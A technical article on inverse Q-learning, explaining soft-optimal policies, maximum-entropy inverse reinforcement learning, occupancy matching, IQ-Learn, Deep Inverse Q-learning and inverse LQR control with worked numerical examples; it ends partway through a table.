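# Inverse Q-learning: recovering rewards and values from demonstrations

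## Demonstrations, rewards and soft-optimal behaviour

Inverse Q-learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn from recorded behaviour. They fit a single Q-function, which rates every action in every situation by its long-run consequences. Both a policy (a rule for acting) and a reward (a numerical measure of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve) can then be derived from it. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known version.

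A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions. In a driving log, for example, the states include the car's position, its speed and the cars nearby, and the actions are steering, braking and accelerating. The logs don't include scores for how good the driving was at each moment. Logs that someone has marked as worth copying, such as those from careful drivers, are called desired or expert demonstrations. Logs marked as examples to avoid, such as those with tailgating and near misses, are called undesired demonstrations. Logs that nobody has checked are unlabelled data.

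Researchers call learning from such recordings imitation learning. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish methods that copy how an expert acts from methods that infer why. They also warn that a learner can pick up a flawed expert's errors, but most of the theory initially assumes that every demonstration is worth copying.

### The decision problem

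The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution p₀ over starting states, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state s', a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

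The Q-function of a policy is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Q-learning is the classic way to find the optimal policy's Q-function when rewards are observed. After each transition, it moves the estimate of Q(s,a) slightly towards r + γ max Q(s',a'), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). Inverse Q-learning instead uses recorded actions without observed rewards.

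One more object does most of the work in what follows. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) π(a|s) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s | π)

The factor 1 − γ makes these frequencies sum to 1, so ρ_π is a probability distribution (some papers omit the factor, which only changes the scale). The average reward of a policy is the weighted sum E_π[r] = Σ ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a). Each possible occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, found by dividing ρ(s,a) by its total over all actions in state s. So a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure ρ_E has matched the expert's behaviour.

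### Soft-optimal behaviour

An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. This policy is a poor model of people because it would give probability zero to the behaviour of a driver who once chose the second-best lane.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning softens the model by adding a bonus of −log π(a|s) to the reward at every step. An action the agent is certain to take earns no bonus, and one it takes with probability one half earns log 2, about 0.69. The average bonus is the causal entropy of the policy, H(π) = E_π[−log π(a|s)].

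The best policy under this bonus has a closed form. Let Q(s,a) include the reward now and all later rewards and bonuses, but not the bonus for the current action. In state s the agent then chooses its probabilities to maximise

Σ_a π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) ]

subject to their summing to 1. Setting the derivative for each action equal to a common multiplier λ gives Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − 1 = λ. So log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) minus something that is the same for every action, and making the probabilities sum to 1 fixes that something as the soft value V(s):

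V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

This is the soft-optimal policy. Substituting it back makes Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) equal V(s) for every action, so V(s) is the most the agent can expect from state s, bonus included. The Q-function must therefore satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

Rearranged, the equation yields the reward that a given Q-function implies, and inverse Q-learning rests on that fact.

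A driver behind a slow lorry has Q = 2 for staying back and Q = 1 for overtaking. The soft value is log(e² + e¹) ≈ 2.31, a little above the ordinary maximum of 2, and the driver stays back with probability 0.73. The difference in Q between the two actions equals the difference in their log-probabilities. If the entropy bonus has weight α, the soft value becomes α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α), which approaches the ordinary maximum as α shrinks to zero. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) uses that limit to recover standard Q-learning from the soft version.

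For a bounded reward, the equation has exactly one solution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for a fixed policy. Applying the right-hand side once multiplies the largest gap between any two candidate Q-functions by at most γ, so repeated application converges. The same argument applies to the soft-optimal policy, because log Σ exp Q never changes by more than the largest change in Q.

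### Copying the actions directly

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to use demonstrations, ignores rewards. It uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, picking the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. It is stable, needs no access to the environment, and is widely used in robotics.

The weakness of behavioural cloning is that the learner's own actions decide which states come next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If the cloned policy errs with probability ε on the expert's states, its extra cost over T steps can reach T²ε, rather than the Tε one might hope for. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, there is roughly a 10% chance of at least one mistake. In driving, a mistake can put the car in a position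 no careful driver was ever in, which the training data don't cover, and the policy may then err on all the remaining steps (up to 100). The expected extra cost can therefore reach 10 instead of 0.1.

The bound does not settle how badly errors compound in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training. But Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that cloning with the log-probability objective does much better when one policy is used for all time steps. For a deterministic expert, the growth is then linear in T, and there is no growth if the total reward has a fixed range. In their experiments, cloned policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game did not get worse as the task got longer. The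 growth is still quadratic if the policy can be a different function at every step.

When actions are continuous, as with steering angles, imitation errors can grow exponentially with the horizon. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems with smooth, stable dynamics where this happens to any smooth, deterministic imitator. The result holds regardless of the training method, so it also covers inverse reinforcement learning from recorded data alone. More complex policies can avoid this growth, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. In practice, nearly all leading robot policies now predict a short sequence of actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the benefit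 of doing so to reduced compounding error, though on a suite of 90 simulated tasks a policy that predicted single actions from slightly old observations did just as well.

### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are optimal, and derives the policy from that reward. Ideally, the reward generalises to states the demonstrator never reached. For example, a driver who brakes for pedestrians at every crossing in the logs presumably wants to avoid hitting them elsewhere too.

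Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) narrowed the choice with a principle from statistics. Among all distributions over behaviour that match the average features of the demonstrations, they chose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference that the data do not support. In a deterministic environment, this gives each path a probability proportional to exp(total reward).

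"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. It modelled the road network as a decision process with more than 300,000 states, in which the destination was an absorbing state (one that ends the episode). The reward was a weighted sum of 22 road features, such as speed limit and type of turn. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for an earlier method and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. The gains are modest, but the method also gives a probability for every route.

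Suppose three routes to the station are equally good, and the first fork separates one of them from the other two. If each branch is valued by its best continuation, the traffic splits evenly at the fork, and the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. Soft values include an entropy bonus, which adds log 2 to the branch with two routes because there is still a choice to make (ignoring discounting). Two thirds of the traffic then takes that branch, and each route gets a third.

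The 2008 formula was only approximate when the environment is random, because it assumed that chance has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the approximation by conditioning each action only on the states seen so far. For example, a driver cannot react to a traffic light that has not changed yet. The solution is the soft Bellman recursion above, without discounting. Of all predictors with the same information, it has the smallest worst-case error in log-probability. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists had already arrived at nearly the same model in a different way.

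### The objective as a game

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave the problem the general form on which inverse Q-learning builds. They wrote it in costs; in rewards it reads

max_r min_π  E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

where E_E[r] is the average reward of the expert, which one estimates from the demonstrations, and ψ is a reward regulariser, a penalty that keeps the reward from growing without limit.

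In this game, the maximisation over r raises the reward of what the expert does and lowers the reward of what the learner does, with a penalty set by ψ. The minimisation over π involves only the terms −E_π[r] − H(π), so it maximises reward plus entropy. This inner problem is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with the current reward, and its solution is the soft-optimal policy.

This is also why the naive solution takes so much computation. Apart from the penalty, the direction in which to change the reward is ρ_E − ρ_π, where ρ_π belongs to the best policy for the current reward. Every small change to the reward makes the old policy out of date, so each update requires another full reinforcement-learning run. Later methods cut the inner run short after a few steps, or alternated the two updates as adversarial training, as Ho and Ermon did. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via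 Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the loop as a major bottleneck, and reports that avoiding it makes training two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives in most settings.

### Matching occupancy measures

The same game has a second reading. If r may be any function at all, the order of max and min does not matter, because the objective is concave in the reward and convex in the occupancy measure. So fix the policy and solve for the reward first. What remains is the maximum over r of Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r), which mathematicians call the convex conjugate of ψ and write ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π). The whole problem becomes

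min_π  ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π)

The learner seeks a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and the reward penalty ψ determines how closeness is measured. Without a penalty, any mismatch lets the reward grow without bound, so the two measures must match exactly. Ho and Ermon point out that this is useless with a finite set of demonstrations, because the learner could never visit a state-action pair that the demonstrations don't include.

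A gentler penalty gives a proper divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Two matter most here:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

χ²(p‖q) = Σ (p − q)²/q

Garg and colleagues list ψ(r) = α E_E[r²] as the penalty that produces the χ² divergence, where α now sets the strength of the penalty. For each state-action pair, the reward that maximises the objective is r = (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E)/(2α), which is positive if the learner visits the pair less often than the expert and negative if it visits more often. Substituting this reward into the objective gives χ²(ρ_π‖ρ_E)/(4α).

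In the lorry example, suppose those are the only two actions. The expert stays back 80% of the time and overtakes 20%, while the learner does each half the time. Then KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22, and χ²(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = 0.09/0.8 + 0.09/0.2 ≈ 0.56. With α = 1/4, the best reward is 0.75 for staying back and −3 for overtaking.

If the expert overtakes only 1% of the time, KL rises to about 1.6 and χ² to about 24. χ² rises so much more because it divides by the expert's frequency, which makes the penalty severe when the learner does what the expert rarely does. If the expert never overtakes, both are infinite. Capping the size of the reward at R_max avoids this and leads to a third measure, total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and expert's frequencies. It is 0.3 in the first case and 0.49 in the second, and it never exceeds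 1.

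## How a Q-function encodes both a reward and a policy

The soft Bellman equation computes a Q-function from a reward. Moving one term to the other side turns it into a formula for the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')], where V(s') = log Σ_a' exp Q(s',a')

Q(s,a) is the total value the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and γ E[V(s')] is the part that comes from the next state onwards. Subtracting the second from the first gives the reward for the action itself. Garg and colleagues call this map from Q-functions to rewards the inverse soft Bellman operator. A learner that uses it doesn't need a separate reward model. Any table or neural network that outputs Q-values gives the policy through exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) and an implicit reward through the operator.

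The expectation is over next states, so the reward depends on the environment's dynamics as well as on Q. A learner with only recordings sees a single next state for each step and has to use that state's value. If transitions are random, the computed reward is therefore noisy but correct on average.

### One reward for each Q-function, one Q-function for each reward

If the learner knows the dynamics, any Q-function determines exactly one reward, because the inverse soft Bellman operator subtracts the discounted expected soft value of the next state from Q. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation for that reward by construction. The learner can therefore search over all Q-functions, because each one corresponds to a reward.

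Two different Q-functions can't give the same reward. If they did, both would solve the soft Bellman equation for that reward, but the contraction argument shows that the equation has only one solution. The operator is therefore one-to-one. Garg and colleagues also show that the soft-optimal policy computed from Q is the best policy for the reward computed from Q.

With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the sum inside V becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute. Algorithms for this case keep a separate policy π and use its own value, V^π(s) = E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], with actions drawn from π. The correspondence still holds for any fixed π, and here the proof is linear algebra. Write Q, r and log π as vectors with one entry per state-action pair, and let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one pair to the next under π. Then

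r = Q − γP(Q − log π)

Q = (I − γP)⁻¹(r − log π) + log π

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because each row of P sums to 1 and γ is below 1, so the series I + γP + γ²P² + … adds up to a finite matrix. Multiplying by that matrix sums rewards and bonuses over all future steps, which is what a Q-function does.

Because of this correspondence between rewards and Q-functions, the maximisation over rewards in the inverse reinforcement learning game can become a maximisation over Q-functions. IQ-Learn optimises the resulting objective.

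### A two-state example

An example environment has two states, s1 and s2, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In s1 the agent can "go", which leads to s2, or "stay", which leaves it in s1. The state s2 is absorbing and has a single action, whose Q-value is 0. In s1 the expert chooses "go" 80% of the time.

A soft-optimal agent's log-probabilities differ by as much as its Q-values, so Q(go) − Q(stay) must equal log(0.8/0.2) = log 4. The simplest choice is Q(go) = log 4 ≈ 1.386 and Q(stay) = 0. Then

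V(s1) = log(4 + 1) ≈ 1.609

r(go) = 1.386 − 0.9 × 0 = 1.386

r(stay) = 0 − 0.9 × 1.609 = −1.448

Staying has a Q-value of zero but a negative reward. It keeps the agent in a state with a value of 1.609, so the immediate reward has to cancel that future value.

Solving the soft Bellman equation forwards from these two rewards recovers the same Q-values. Starting from V(s1) = 0, successive estimates of Q(stay) are −1.448, −0.149, −0.025 and −0.005. The error shrinks much faster than the guaranteed factor of 0.9 per round because the agent stays only a fifth of the time. The implied rewards also depend on the dynamics. If "go" failed one time in ten and left the agent in s1, the same Q-values would imply r(go) = 1.386 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.609 ≈ 1.241.

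Now add 1 to both Q-values in s1. The difference between them is still log 4, so the agent still goes 80% of the time, but V(s1) rises to 2.609 and the rewards become 2.386 and −1.348. Other shifts work just as well:

| Added to both Q-values | V(s1) | r(go) | r(stay) | Probability of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.609 | 1.386 | −1.448 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.609 | 2.386 | −1.348 | 0.8 |
| −1.386 | 0.223 | 0 | −1.587 | 0.8 |
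| 14.485 | 16.094 | 15.871 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the third row, going gives zero reward and staying gives a negative reward. In the last row, staying gives zero reward and going gives a large positive reward. These rewards suggest different motives for the expert to leave s1, but no amount of data from this environment could distinguish them.

So Q fixes the reward, but observed behaviour does not fix Q. Since Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), the operator can be written as

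r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]

Demonstrations determine the first term but not V. Every choice of V gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly, so one number per state remains free. IQ-Learn sets these numbers through a penalty on the reward that favours small rewards. The choice of V matters most when someone reuses the reward in a different environment.

### Deep Inverse Q-learning

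The name "inverse Q-learning" is older than IQ-Learn. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues used it in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) for a method that computes rewards from the expert's action probabilities by solving linear equations.

They also assume that the expert picks actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), but their Q-function obeys the ordinary Bellman equation, which values the next state by its best action and gives no entropy bonus. Define

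η(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γ max_a' E[Q(s',a')]

where π_E is the expert's policy. In a state with n actions, the n rewards must then satisfy

r(s,a) = η(s,a) + the average of r(s,b) − η(s,b) over the other actions b

This can hold for every action only if r − η is the same for all actions in the state. The method therefore finds the rewards only up to an additive constant per state, as in the two-state example. The proof in the paper's appendix shows this in matrix form. The n equations have rank n − 1, so a solution always exists but is not unique, and a least-squares solver picks one.

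The usual least-squares solution is the one with the smallest norm, which makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the two-state example, it gives rewards of 1.260 for going and −1.260 for staying, with Q-values of 1.260 and −0.126. For the same Q-values, the inverse soft Bellman operator gives a reward of −1.461 for staying. This is lower by 0.201, the discounted difference between the soft value of s1 and its highest Q-value.

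When the environment has terminal states and no loops, the method needs only one backward pass, because the value after a terminal state is zero and each earlier state's value depends only on later ones. With loops, it repeats the pass until the estimates converge. In both cases, it avoids solving a new reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. The expert doesn't have to be soft-optimal. Kalweit and colleagues show that any policy that gives every action nonzero probability can be written in the form exp Q, so the assumption restricts the Q-functions rather than the experts. For actions the expert never takes, they add a tiny probability to avoid log 0, which introduces a small error.

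They conclude that the method can recover the true reward if the data come from a true soft-choice expert. Given the rank of the equations, I think it recovers only a reward that reproduces the expert's action probabilities, which equals the true reward only if the solver's constants happen to be right.

When the dynamics are unknown, a sampling version estimates the action probabilities by counting. It also learns a "shifted" Q-function, the discounted value of what follows an action, excluding the action's own reward. The deep version replaces the tables with neural networks, including one for the reward, whereas IQ-Learn has no separate reward network.

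The first test used Objectworld, a standard benchmark in which an agent moves around a 32 × 32 grid with 50 coloured objects, and 30% of moves go in a random direction. The score is how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward, so lower is better. The data were 1.7 million transitions whose action frequencies exactly matched the expert's.

| Method | Value lost | Time to converge |
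|---|---|---|
| Linear equations, known dynamics | 0.09 | 1.8 minutes |
| Sampling version | 1.47 | 21 minutes |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 11.58 | 8.1 hours |
| The same, with one inner step per update | 4.33 | 12.2 hours |

The speed gain comes from avoiding the repeated inner runs. The accuracy figures deserve more caution, because the maximum-entropy baseline could only represent rewards that are linear in the features, and the score measures the policy, not the reward. A method built to copy the expert's action probabilities should do well when the data contain them exactly. A maximum-entropy method with a neural-network reward generalised very well from 8 to 256 trajectories, and the new methods overtook it only with more data.

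### Adding rules the demonstrator never followed

A reward is more useful than a copied policy when the learner must obey rules that the demonstrator did not. Kalweit and colleagues handle this with a second Q-function, which uses the recovered reward but considers only permitted actions at the next step:

Q_C(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ max E[Q_C(s',a')], over permitted actions a'

The agent then picks the best permitted action under Q_C. Deleting forbidden actions from the original policy would be worse, because the original Q-values are computed as if the agent could still make forbidden moves later. For example, a lane may have a high Q-value only because it allows an illegal overtake two steps ahead.

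They tried this in a traffic simulator on a three-lane highway, where the agent chose between keeping its lane, moving left and moving right. Separate controllers handled speed and collisions. The expert was an agent trained without the German rule to keep right when there is a gap of at least 20 seconds. After learning from 50,000 of the expert's recorded steps, the constrained agent drove almost as fast as the expert and broke no rules in 260 test scenarios. Because the method rules out violations in advance, their absence is expected, and the small loss of speed is the more informative result. About half an hour of driving (1,000 steps) was enough for good performance.

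Kalweit and colleagues also trained a constrained agent on the simulator's true reward, with the same number of samples and iterations, and it did much worse. They hypothesize that the recovered reward already contains long-term information. That seems plausible, since the recovered reward is computed from the expert's action probabilities, which reflect the consequences the expert expected. They left a version with soft Q-learning to future work.

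### Inverse Q-learning in control theory

Control engineers use the same name for a parallel line of work, on systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state x and the input u:

x' = Ax + Bu

The linear-quadratic regulator minimises a total cost in which each step adds xᵀNx + uᵀRu, where x is the state, u is the input, the matrix N penalises deviations and the matrix R penalises effort. The lowest total cost from state x has the form xᵀWx, and the best input is u = Kx, where the gain K is a fixed matrix. The inverse problem is to find a cost under which the expert's gain is optimal.

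Once R is chosen, W determines N. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, write the relation as

N = W − AᵀWA + AᵀWB(R + BᵀWB)⁻¹BᵀWA

This plays the same role as the inverse soft Bellman operator. It recovers the immediate cost by subtracting the cost of the best input, and the value of what follows under that input, from the value of the current state.

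In a system with a single state variable x, where x' = x + u, an expert who halves x at every step has K = −0.5. With R = 1, the formulas give W = 1 and N = 0.5. With R = 2, they give W = 2 and N = 1 for the same behaviour. Fixing R removes the ambiguity here but not in general. With two state variables and one input, the expert's gain contains two numbers, while the symmetric matrix N contains three independent ones. Nguyen and Dao note that infinitely many costs fit whenever the rank of B is smaller than the number of state variables.

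*Inverse Reinforcement Q-Learning Through Expert Imitation for Discrete-Time Systems* (Xue, Lian and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds such a cost from the expert's trajectories without knowing A or B, and shows that this cost is not unique. *Inverse Value Iteration and Q-Learning* (Lian, Xue and colleagues, 2024) does the same for continuous-time systems.

Du, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this work to systems with sudden random shocks, such as credit defaults or cyberattacks, in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps*. Their algorithm starts from a guess for N and uses the expert's trajectories to fit a Q-function, which here is a quadratic in x and u. It computes the gain that this Q-function implies, raises N by an amount that depends on the squared difference between that gain and the expert's, and repeats until N stops changing. No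 step needs new data. Du and colleagues prove that every gain the algorithm computes keeps the system stable, and that the process converges to a valid cost if the first guess lies below such a cost.

These methods all solve a Bellman equation for the cost instead of the value, but they get different information from the expert. A soft-choice expert's action frequencies show how much better one action is than another. An expert who always applies u = Kx shows only which input is best, and the rest has to come from assuming a quadratic cost. Because u is then always the same multiple of x, the recordings also can't separate the effect of the input from that of the state, so Du and colleagues add a small probing noise to the expert's input. This is easy in simulation but harder with logs already collected.

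The quadratic form also limits which policies can be optimal. With an unrestricted reward, any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. But Nguyen and Dao show that some stabilising gains are not optimal for any standard quadratic cost, which can happen when the learner's system differs from the expert's. They add a term that multiplies state and input to cover these cases. They also replace the repeated updates with a convex optimisation problem, because the iterative methods repeatedly invert matrices, which can amplify estimation errors.

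## IQ-Learn: fitting the Q-function to demonstrations

IQ-Learn, short for inverse soft-Q learning, replaces the two unknowns of the inverse reinforcement learning game, the reward and the policy, with a single one, the Q-function. Garg and colleagues start from the objective

L(π, r) = E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

which one maximises over rewards and minimises over policies.

### From rewards to Q-functions

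For a fixed policy π, r = Q − γ E[V^π(s')], where V^π is the policy's own soft value. Substituting this into L changes the variable and nothing else:

J(π, Q) = E_E[Q − γV^π(s')] − E_π[Q − γV^π(s')] − H(π) − ψ(Q − γ E[V^π(s')])

The two middle terms are averages over the learner's own behaviour, so estimating them directly would require fresh data after every change of policy. They can be simplified first. Since H(π) is the average of −log π(a|s), the two terms combine into −E_π[Q − log π − γV^π(s')]. The average of Q − log π over the policy's actions is V^π(s) by definition, which leaves −E_π[V^π(s) − γV^π(s')].

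Now write that average out over time, with V₀, V₁, V₂ for the average value of the state at steps 0, 1 and 2:

(1 − γ) [ (V₀ − γV₁) + γ(V₁ − γV₂) + γ²(V₂ − γV₃) + … ] = (1 − γ) V₀

Every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. The learner's reward plus entropy therefore equals (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)], where s₀ is a start state. This agrees with the definition of V^π(s₀) as the discounted total of reward and entropy that the policy collects from s₀.

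The cancellation holds for states visited by any policy, not only the learner, because V^π depends only on the state and all policies share the same initial-state distribution. The practical algorithm relies on this.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) repeats the derivation for γ = 1 and deterministic transitions. Occupancy must then be defined by visit counts instead of discounted frequencies, and the factor 1 − γ disappears. Before any penalty is added, the objective is E_E[Q(s,a) − V(s')] − E[V(s₀)].

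### Solving for the policy

Garg and colleagues restrict the reward regulariser to an average over the expert's state-action pairs, ψ(r) = E_E[g(r)], and write g(x) = x − φ(x) for a concave function φ. Then E_E[r] − ψ(r) is simply E_E[φ(r)], and the objective becomes

J(π, Q) = E_E[ φ(Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s')]) ] − (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)]

With φ(x) = x there is no penalty. If φ flattens out, each further increase in the expert's reward adds less to the objective.

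The policy now appears only inside V^π, and in every state

V^π(s) = V(s) − KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_Q(·|s))

where π_Q is the soft-optimal policy exp(Q − V). The KL divergence is never negative, so V^π(s) is largest when π = π_Q, and this holds in all states at once. Take the driver behind the lorry, whose Q-values of 2 and 1 give a soft value of 2.313. A driver who tosses a coin gets an average Q of 1.5 and an entropy bonus of 0.693, which makes 2.193. The gap of 0.120 is the KL divergence between the coin toss and the soft-optimal policy.

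If φ is non-decreasing, a higher V^π in any state can only lower J. The policy that minimises J is therefore the one that maximises V^π, which is π_Q. No inner reinforcement-learning run is necessary, and only a maximisation over Q remains:

J*(Q) = E_E[ φ(Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

Stanford AI Lab's *Learning to Imitate* illustrates this with a saddle-shaped surface over policies and Q-functions. The pairs (π_Q, Q) form a curve on the surface, and along that curve the surface is shaped like a hill.

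### What the objective trades off

Maximizing J* raises the implied reward on the expert's data while holding down the value of the start states. The second term stops the learner from gaining by raising all Q-values equally. Adding a constant c to every Q-value raises every implied reward by (1 − γ)c, but it also raises the start-state term by (1 − γ)c, and without a reward penalty the two cancel. The learner can gain only by raising Q for the expert's actions relative to the alternatives.

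Without the penalty, this is a familiar objective. Applying the telescoping identity to the expert's visits gives

E_E[r] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] = E_E[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_E[log π_Q(a|s)]

which is the log-probability that behavioural cloning maximises. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that these terms stay the same under every state-by-state shift of Q, and describes the reward that the penalty then selects as a preference of the penalty rather than an identification of the true reward.

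In the two-state example, let s1 be the start state and keep the value of s2 at 0. With φ(x) = x − x²/4, the four shifts of the Q-values that gave identical behaviour score as follows:

| Added to both Q-values | E_E[log π_Q] | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.061 | 0.060 | −0.121 |
| 1 | −0.061 | 0.150 | −0.211 |
| −1.386 | −0.061 | 0.015 | −0.076 |
| 14.485 | −0.061 | 6.144 | −6.205 |

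The first column of scores is constant, and the penalty favours the third row.

None of these rows is the optimum, because the learner can also change its behaviour. The full maximum has rewards of 0.03 for going and −1.20 for staying, and the resulting policy goes 71% of the time instead of the expert's 80%. The best reward for this φ is 2(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E), which is zero wherever the learner matches the expert, so some mismatch has to remain to keep the reward that sustains the behaviour. With a penalty ten times weaker, the policy goes 79% of the time. Garg and colleagues note that the learned policy stays close to the expert's but may not equal it. They also weight the entropy bonus by 0.01 or less in most of their experiments, so much smaller rewards are enough to sustain the expert's behaviour.

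### Concavity, and what the χ² penalty changes

The soft value log Σ exp Q is a convex function of the Q-values, so the implied reward Q − γ E[V(s')] is concave in Q. The φ term applies a non-decreasing concave function to this reward, so it is also concave, as is the start-state term, −(1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]. J* is therefore concave, and gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. This holds when Q is a table with one entry per state-action pair, but J* is generally not concave in the weights of a neural network.

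The same composition rule determines which extensions keep the property. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2024) gives each agent in a team its own Q-function, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. "Mixing" networks combine the agents' values and rewards into team totals. Written as a minimisation, the objective stays convex in the agents' Q-values if the mixing networks are convex and non-decreasing. *SPRINQL* (2024), a method for suboptimal demonstrations, uses a different reward regulariser and loses both the closed-form policy and the guarantee of a unique solution. It maximises a concave lower bound on its objective instead.

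The χ² penalty, which Garg and colleagues use most, also breaks the rule. It corresponds to

φ(x) = x − x²/4α

where a larger α now means a weaker penalty (elsewhere in the same paper the penalty is αr², the convention used earlier for the χ² divergence). This φ rises until x = 2α and falls after that. If the implied reward of an expert action exceeds 2α, a further increase lowers the objective, and the argument that π_Q minimises J no longer holds.

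Garg and colleagues deal with this in an appendix. For a fixed policy, the best reward satisfies φ'(r) = ρ_π/ρ_E. A ratio of frequencies can't be negative, so the best reward lies where φ is still rising. They define the feasibility region as the set of pairs (π, Q) whose implied rewards all lie there. The solution is in this region, and all the earlier results hold throughout it. They concede that J is "not so well-behaved" outside it.

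In the tabular case, any Q at which the gradient of J* vanishes is a global maximum, even though J* may not be concave in Q. For any Q, π_Q is the best policy for the reward that Q implies, so J*(Q) equals the minimum of L over policies at that reward. As a function of the reward, this minimum is concave for every concave φ, whether or not φ is monotone. The map between rewards and Q-functions is one-to-one and smooth in both directions, so a zero gradient in Q implies a zero gradient in the reward, and concavity makes that point a global maximum.

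The region matters more when the algorithm trains a separate policy. If the implied reward of an expert step is above 2α, minimising J over the policy raises that reward further by lowering V^π(s'), which moves the policy away from π_Q. An adversarial update that follows the gradient of J can therefore move the policy in the wrong direction. IQ-Learn always moves the policy towards π_Q, and Garg and colleagues argue that this guarantees convergence given enough steps.

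In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) raise a more basic objection, about the shape of J*. They observe that without the entropy bonus and the penalty, IQ-Learn's objective is the same as theirs, E_E[Q(s,a) − Q(s,π)], where Q(s,π) is the average of Q over the policy's actions. IQ-Learn solves for the policy first, which leaves J*, a function of Q that can be far from smooth. With no entropy bonus, for example, V(s) becomes the ordinary maximum of Q over actions, which has a kink wherever two actions tie for the maximum. They argue that this is why IQ-Learn needs to regularise both the policy and Q so heavily.

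Their algorithm, SPOIL, solves for Q first and changes the policy in small steps. When every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features, the number of expert samples needed to come within ε of the expert's performance grows roughly as d/ε², however complicated the expert's policy is. They see no clear way to prove a comparable result for IQ-Learn's objective. In their tests on three simple control tasks, a neural-network version of SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn, so the objection has more support in theory than in practice.

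### Choosing the regulariser

The table shows which divergences result from different choices of φ and hard limits on the reward. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint.

| Reward property | φ(x) | Divergence minimised | Best reward against a given learner |
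|---|---|---|---|
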